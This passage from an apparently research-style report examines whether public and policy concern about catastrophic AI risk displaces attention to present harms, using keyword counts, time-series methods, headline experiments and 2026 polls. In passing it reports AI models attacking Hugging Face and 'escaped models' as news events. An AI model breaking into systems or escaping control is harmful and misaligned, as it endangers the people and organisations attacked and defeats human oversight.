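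The scores are a rough measure, because they rest on one language model's judgement of scattered quotations, and members may hold views they have not stated publicly. But they date from six months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, so repeating the scoring with the same instructions would give a before-and-after comparison of individual members, which none of the other counts offers.

### What the counts miss

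Keyword counts often include texts that aren't about the subject. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) cites an article containing both "threat" and "artificial intelligence". The threat was government action against universities, and AI came up only because the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had mentioned the technology's "beneficial use". In Sweden, Bruinsma and colleagues' search for AI returned 318 opinion pieces. They read the pieces and found that only 74 were really about AI.

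Keyword counts are harder to interpret for long articles, because a long article will contain a word from almost any list. In Schiff's data, about 90% of the *New York Times* articles contained an innovation keyword and more than two-thirds contained an ethics keyword, but these figures are weak evidence of what the articles were mainly about.

A single mention of a search term can also express two different fears. At a House hearing in June 2025, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which people fight a rogue AI army. He described the army as a form of artificial general intelligence, then warned that China was trying to dominate the technology (U.S. Congress, 2025). A search would find one mention of the term, but a reader has to judge what worried him. He seems to have feared both losing control to machines and losing a race to China.

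Language models can use context, but they make mistakes of their own. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o put 14.6% of a test sample in a plainly wrong category. Bruinsma and colleagues tried using a language model to classify risk and found it unreliable. Both teams used models from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably do better.

Grading how thoroughly a text covers a risk also helps. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) rates each federal document's coverage of a risk as none, minimal or good, so a passing mention counts less than a full discussion.

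Even a perfect count would not show what caused a change, because attention to AI was rising anyway. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 30 years of *New York Times* coverage that found growing concern about losing control of AI. The share of company annual reports that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023 and 41.2% in 2025, according to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). When attention is rising this fast, almost any event will seem to have increased it.

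Several events in September 2026 also fell too close together for a monthly count to separate them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on September 3, the same day OpenAI released its model Astra. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, and Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. House members had also grouped events together when they asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings that August. Their letter, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), cited disclosures by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

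### How to isolate the effect of one event

The standard way to deal with a rising trend is an interrupted time series. The researcher takes many weeks of data from before an event, works out where attention was heading, and measures how far it departed from that path afterwards. In its simplest form:

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Y is attention in week t, for example the number of statements in Congress about catastrophic risk from AI. T is the week of the event, and D is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. The term b is the existing trend, c is the immediate jump and d is the change in the trend afterwards. A focusing event whose effect fades quickly would have a positive c and a negative d. If attention was already accelerating, the researcher would need to model the existing trend as a curve, because a straight line would make an event that had no effect appear to have increased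 attention.

Other causes affect all issues at once, such as Congress returning from recess, and a comparison with an unrelated issue can remove much of their influence. Suppose the trend predicts 42 statements about catastrophic AI risk in the week after an event, and members of Congress make 60. In the same week, statements about an unrelated issue are 10% above their own trend because Congress has just returned. Raising the AI forecast by the same 10% gives about 46, so the event added about 14 statements, not 18.

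The comparison issue has to be one that the event could not affect. An issue like gene editing safety would be a better choice than present harms from AI, even though present harms follow many of the same news cycles as catastrophic risk. An event about catastrophic risk could pull attention away from present harms, which would make the event's effect look larger than it was. Present harms should instead have their own time series. If attention to catastrophic risk rose above its forecast while attention to present harms fell below its own, that would be evidence of displacement. If both rose above their forecasts, that would be evidence of spillover.

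However, researchers can't separate the effects of two AI events in the same week by comparing AI with another issue. They need daily data and events that don't fall close to others. The robocall in President Biden's cloned voice and the fake images of Taylor Swift are poor candidates because they came only days apart, and Coxon's resignation is not much better.

The Hugging Face attack is more promising because the public heard about the break-in on July 16 but learned only on July 21 that OpenAI's models were responsible. News coverage between those dates could show how people reacted to what looked like an ordinary crime. A further jump in coverage after July 21 would be better evidence of a reaction to loss of control, although some of the jump would be due to OpenAI's fame.

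Researchers could check such a result by running the same calculation on dozens of dates when nothing notable happened. If many of those dates also showed a jump, the method would be picking up ordinary variation in the news.

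## Does concern about one kind of AI risk displace the other?

It is hard to tell from counts of documents and news stories what an event caused and what was already under way. Experiments can separate the two better, at least for opinions. A researcher can show some people a warning of catastrophe, show others nothing, and then ask everyone how much they worry about misinformation or lost jobs. This can test part of the objection Timnit Gebru and her colleagues raised in 2023, that the pause letter drew attention away from what AI companies were already doing.

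### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the objection as a formal argument. Existential risk, in this debate, mostly means the risk of human extinction. According to the first premise, talk about it has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives come to dominate public debate on AI policy, and they argue for self-regulation.
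- Companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
- Political leaders write legislation about possible future AI.

The second premise is that, if these effects occur, the talk distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find gaps in both premises. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives were prominent among the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, but so were academics with no product to sell. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the assessment isn't neutral, though its point about ChatGPT is still a good one.

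Politicians have also raised this objection. A committee of Britain's House of Lords said that fears about AI threatening human existence are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

All four supposed effects concern investors, companies and politicians, but researchers have mostly tested whether a warning of catastrophe changes what ordinary readers worry about.

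### Three experiments with headlines

The main evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, allowed nobody to take part twice, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

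Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

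Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up several things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. They used all three measures in the third study.

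The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines had no effect, raised to account for the dozens of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
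| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are also positive, though only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from chance. If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, most of the seven should be negative.

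The exception is the second study, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. After adjustment, this difference just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it, and the gap between the two results is larger than chance would usually produce. The gap might be because half the participants in the second study were British, or because each of them rated only one statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third study rated all the statements.

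The existential headlines could have reduced concern slightly without the third study detecting it, but a fall of half a point on the ten-point scale is very unlikely. Working back from the unadjusted P-values gives 95% ranges for likelihood and impact that both start at about 0.2 points below zero.

In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Hoes was more cautious in her conclusion than the paper's title. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risk is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

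### What a rating leaves out

A rating scale lets a person give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose between them. Participants in the first two studies also ranked outcomes, which is closer to making a choice, but the article's results cover only the ratings.

Another weakness is that the control group read nothing, so a difference between it and the people who read about catastrophe could come from reading AI headlines of any kind. This matters most for the first study's increase in concern about immediate risks, which looks like spillover but might have followed any five alarming stories about technology.

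Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is also odd, because someone who took the question literally should have rated the end of humanity far above a biased hiring tool. Some people may have been expressing general unease about AI, in which case the ratings don't separate the two concerns as well as the study's design requires.

The participants rated the risks once, after reading a few paragraphs, two years before the attack on Hugging Face. Weeks of coverage of a real event might have a different effect, in either direction.

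*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, sensibly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, while leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. That could happen even if no one became less worried about those harms.

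### The direction nobody has tested

Hoes and Gilardi asked whether warnings of catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. The reverse question is whether stories about consumer-facing failures, such as fake nude pictures or a suicide linked to a chatbot, make people more or less worried about catastrophe. There appears to be no published experiment designed to answer it.

The effect need not be the same in both directions. A warning that AI could kill everyone implies that AI is powerful, and a powerful technology could plausibly do smaller damage too. A news story about a fake nude picture implies much less about whether AI could escape human control. The story might still raise concern about catastrophe by showing that companies release products carelessly, or it might lower that concern by persuading people that the real problem with AI is a familiar one that age checks and takedown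 rules can fix.

Some people who fear extinction from AI reverse Gebru's complaint, saying that campaigns about bias have made the word "safety" sound partisan, so Republicans stop listening before anyone mentions loss of control. President Trump's order on "woke" AI shows that complaints about bias can become partisan, but not that they changed anyone's view of extinction.

The research closest to this question comes from four people at campaigning and policy organisations, which have a practical interest in finding a message that works. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble imagining exponential growth. They report that concern about AI rises when the message is about something more immediate, such as jobs.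 But concern about AI in general differs from concern about catastrophe. Someone alarmed by the jobs message might want retraining programmes and have no opinion on frontier models.

Hoes and Gilardi's public data may already answer part of the question. Their second group read about immediate harms and then rated existential risks, and the article plots those ratings for the third study without estimating the effect. A better test would use real news reports, include a control group that reads about something unrelated, and ask participants to divide a fixed number of hearing days among several problems, so that more time for one would mean less for another.

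### What the autumn 2026 polls can show

The events of 2026 provided a rough natural test of this question. By mid-September, Americans had heard about the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown. If fear for human survival competes with everyday worries about AI, those worries should have fallen.

Polls can show this only if pollsters asked the same question before and after, which they seldom did. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. YouGov has the longest series on extinction. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In November, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question, and 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs reported that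 the figure was 36% by the beginning of December 2024.

The decline between 2023 and 2024 is large enough to be real. YouGov tried a modified version of the question in April 2023 and got nearly the same result, so small changes in wording probably don't explain it. Deepfakes and the first lawsuit over a teenager's suicide were in the news during those months, which fits displacement. But the decline fits Downs's issue-attention cycle just as well, because the public warnings of spring 2023 had faded and interest would have declined with them. The late 2024 survey also gives little sign that worry about jobs had taken over, since 72% of respondents weren't concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI.

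By September 2026, concern about AI causing human extinction had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read the same news about escaped models, so the events alone can't explain the difference. Republicans had heard their president call the danger a hoax. With only two dates to compare, we also can't tell how much of the increase among liberals came before the summer.

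Pollsters asked two questions about AI's wider effects more than once in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, compared with 36% in August. The 39% was the highest figure since Reuters and the pollster Ipsos began asking in March, but the poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so the increase since August could be chance.

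Neither result suggests that worry about everyday AI harms fell while rogue AI was in the headlines, or shows much spillover. The questions are broad, though, so someone who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society may have been thinking about jobs, deepfakes or Coxon's warning.

No pollster seems to have asked both about human survival and about jobs, in the same words, before and after the summer. The polls therefore can't establish whether the two worries rose together. They do show that both were common in the autumn:

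- Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This question is milder than YouGov's, because something can threaten human survival without ending it, so the figure doesn't mean that concern has doubled since 2024.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans were also concerned about AI taking jobs.
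- About 8 in 10 adults told the AP-NORC Center that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

The AP-NORC figures are the most useful of these because they imply that many people hold both views. If 80% of adults gave each answer, at least 60% must have given both.

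Party differences also fit poorly with displacement. In the AP-NORC poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to care about AI's environmental harm, a present problem, and to think AI was developing too fast. In YouGov's data, liberals worried more about extinction. If people had a limited capacity to worry about AI, the group that worried more about one problem should worry less about another. However, parties are crude groups, and distrust of the Trump administration could increase all of these concerns at once.

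Quinnipiac did ask people to choose, and more were concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). Humans using AI to harm humanity could be making deepfakes or biological weapons, so people weren't choosing between present harms and catastrophe.

When a question covers many harms, extinction tends to rank low. In March 2026, YouGov asked how concerned Americans were about technology in general. Large majorities worried about misinformation (84%), privacy (83%) and children's development (79%), while 41% worried that a technology would end the human race. The question didn't mention AI, so the 41% doesn't belong in YouGov's series on AI, but the order of the concerns matches what Hoes and Gilardi found.

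### Concern that takes up no attention

People can hold several worries at once partly because they don't have to act on many of them. Between May 29 and June 3, 2026, a poll of 3,008 registered voters found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

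The title is a little unfair, because some of those voters may think that nothing can be done, and others may not have meant "likely" very seriously. But politicians respond mainly to the issues on which people vote, and a list limited to two issues forces voters to choose among issues in a way that a rating scale does not. A chatbot scandal could leave the 27% unchanged and still move AI onto or off a voter's list, which an experiment that measured only concern would not detect.

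The September events attracted attention as well as concern. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. The poll had no comparable question about deepfakes or about chatbots and children, so it is unclear whether those stories lost readers.

### Searches, grants and followers in 2023

Evidence about attention and money is older and weaker than evidence about opinion. In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance and leaned toward the people worried about extinction reviewed the available evidence on government policy, Google searches, Twitter followers and grants, along with a comparison to environmentalism. The review found no clear sign that concern about existential risk had drawn resources away from present harms.

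Grants are the most concrete evidence. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount nearly quadrupled. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, received $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three in 2021. On November 1, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

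Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. Funders who care about social justice are probably the least likely to switch to funding work on extinction risk. Competition would show up sooner among government research agencies or new donors, which the analysis did not cover.

The analysis used a statistical model of Google search data from January 2022 onward to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, after allowing for interest in AI as a whole. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. An increase of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk came with an increase of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, a decrease of 0.3 for copyright, and a decrease of about 0.1 for "AI ethics", with a 95% range that excludes zero for the last. The written conclusions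 mention copyright as a possible exception but not the decrease for "AI ethics", which is small but closer to what the critics feared.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes the other factors driving searches for existential risk are unrelated to those driving searches for the other topics. A busy week of AI news could easily affect both. The author accepted that the model was inaccurate and called the evidence weak.

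Several critics of the extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the spring of 2023, so the warnings did not silence them. But people may have followed them to hear the other side of the argument about extinction rather than to learn about biased software.

On policy, the analysis cited President Biden's executive order, which covered both kinds of risk. The Bletchley summit was less reassuring, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labour is reasonable as long as those bodies and governments do address present harms.

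### Complements or competitors

Many people who work on AI policy think concern about present harms and concern about catastrophic risk reinforce each other. One argument is that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's existing social and political effects could worsen other threats to humanity, even if nobody builds an AI that escapes control. For example, a country flooded with false information might respond worse to a pandemic. If so, some work on present harms also addresses catastrophic risk. The paper proposes mechanisms but doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

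Another argument is that competing for attention could reduce both groups' influence on policy. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021), published before ChatGPT drew wide attention to the dispute, warned that groups who treat policymakers' attention as a fixed quantity may damage each other's credibility. Officials may come to see them as rival lobbies rather than as experts. The paper compares the dispute with debates over three older technologies. Nanotechnology specialists fought in public in 2003, which left outsiders with a caricature of the field. Biologists worried about genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on shared standards. Scientists who opposed missile defences focused on a few concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

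The comparison has limits, because the biologists at Asilomar mostly agreed that there was a risk to manage, while many people who campaign on bias think extinction from AI is a fantasy. Stix and Maas answer with an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute alone. For example, children's groups supported California's SB 53, a law about catastrophes. The public may also agree in this way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and a person could want this because they worry about chatbots or about extinction.

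Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, has said publicly that he was wrong. He thinks there has been no distraction, either in individual opinion or among the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, the two camps have often benefited from each other since Biden's order, though they are unwilling to work together.

The argument for displacement is that attention is scarce. Officials, reporters and donors can follow only so much, and they tend to concentrate on the same subjects because they take cues from one another. But scarcity alone doesn't determine which subject loses attention. Suppose a committee has 40 hearing days a year and gives four to AI, three on present harms and one on catastrophe. After a scandal about chatbots and children, it might give AI eight days, six on present harms and two on catastrophe. Both concerns would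 gain, and an unrelated subject, such as airline fees, would lose four days. If the committee instead keeps AI at four days and spends them all on chatbots, catastrophe loses its only hearing. The two sides could therefore agree that attention is limited and still disagree about whether AI's total can grow.

Total attention to AI has grown a great deal since 2022, which supports the complements argument for hearings and news coverage. The argument is less convincing for expertise, because a committee can add a hearing within weeks, but finding and training someone who can draft a law on testing frontier models takes much longer. Even campaigners who support the same bill have to decide which clause to give up when legislators ask for a concession. Displacement is therefore more likely in the drafting of bills than in public opinion, but neither the experiments nor the polls covered drafting.
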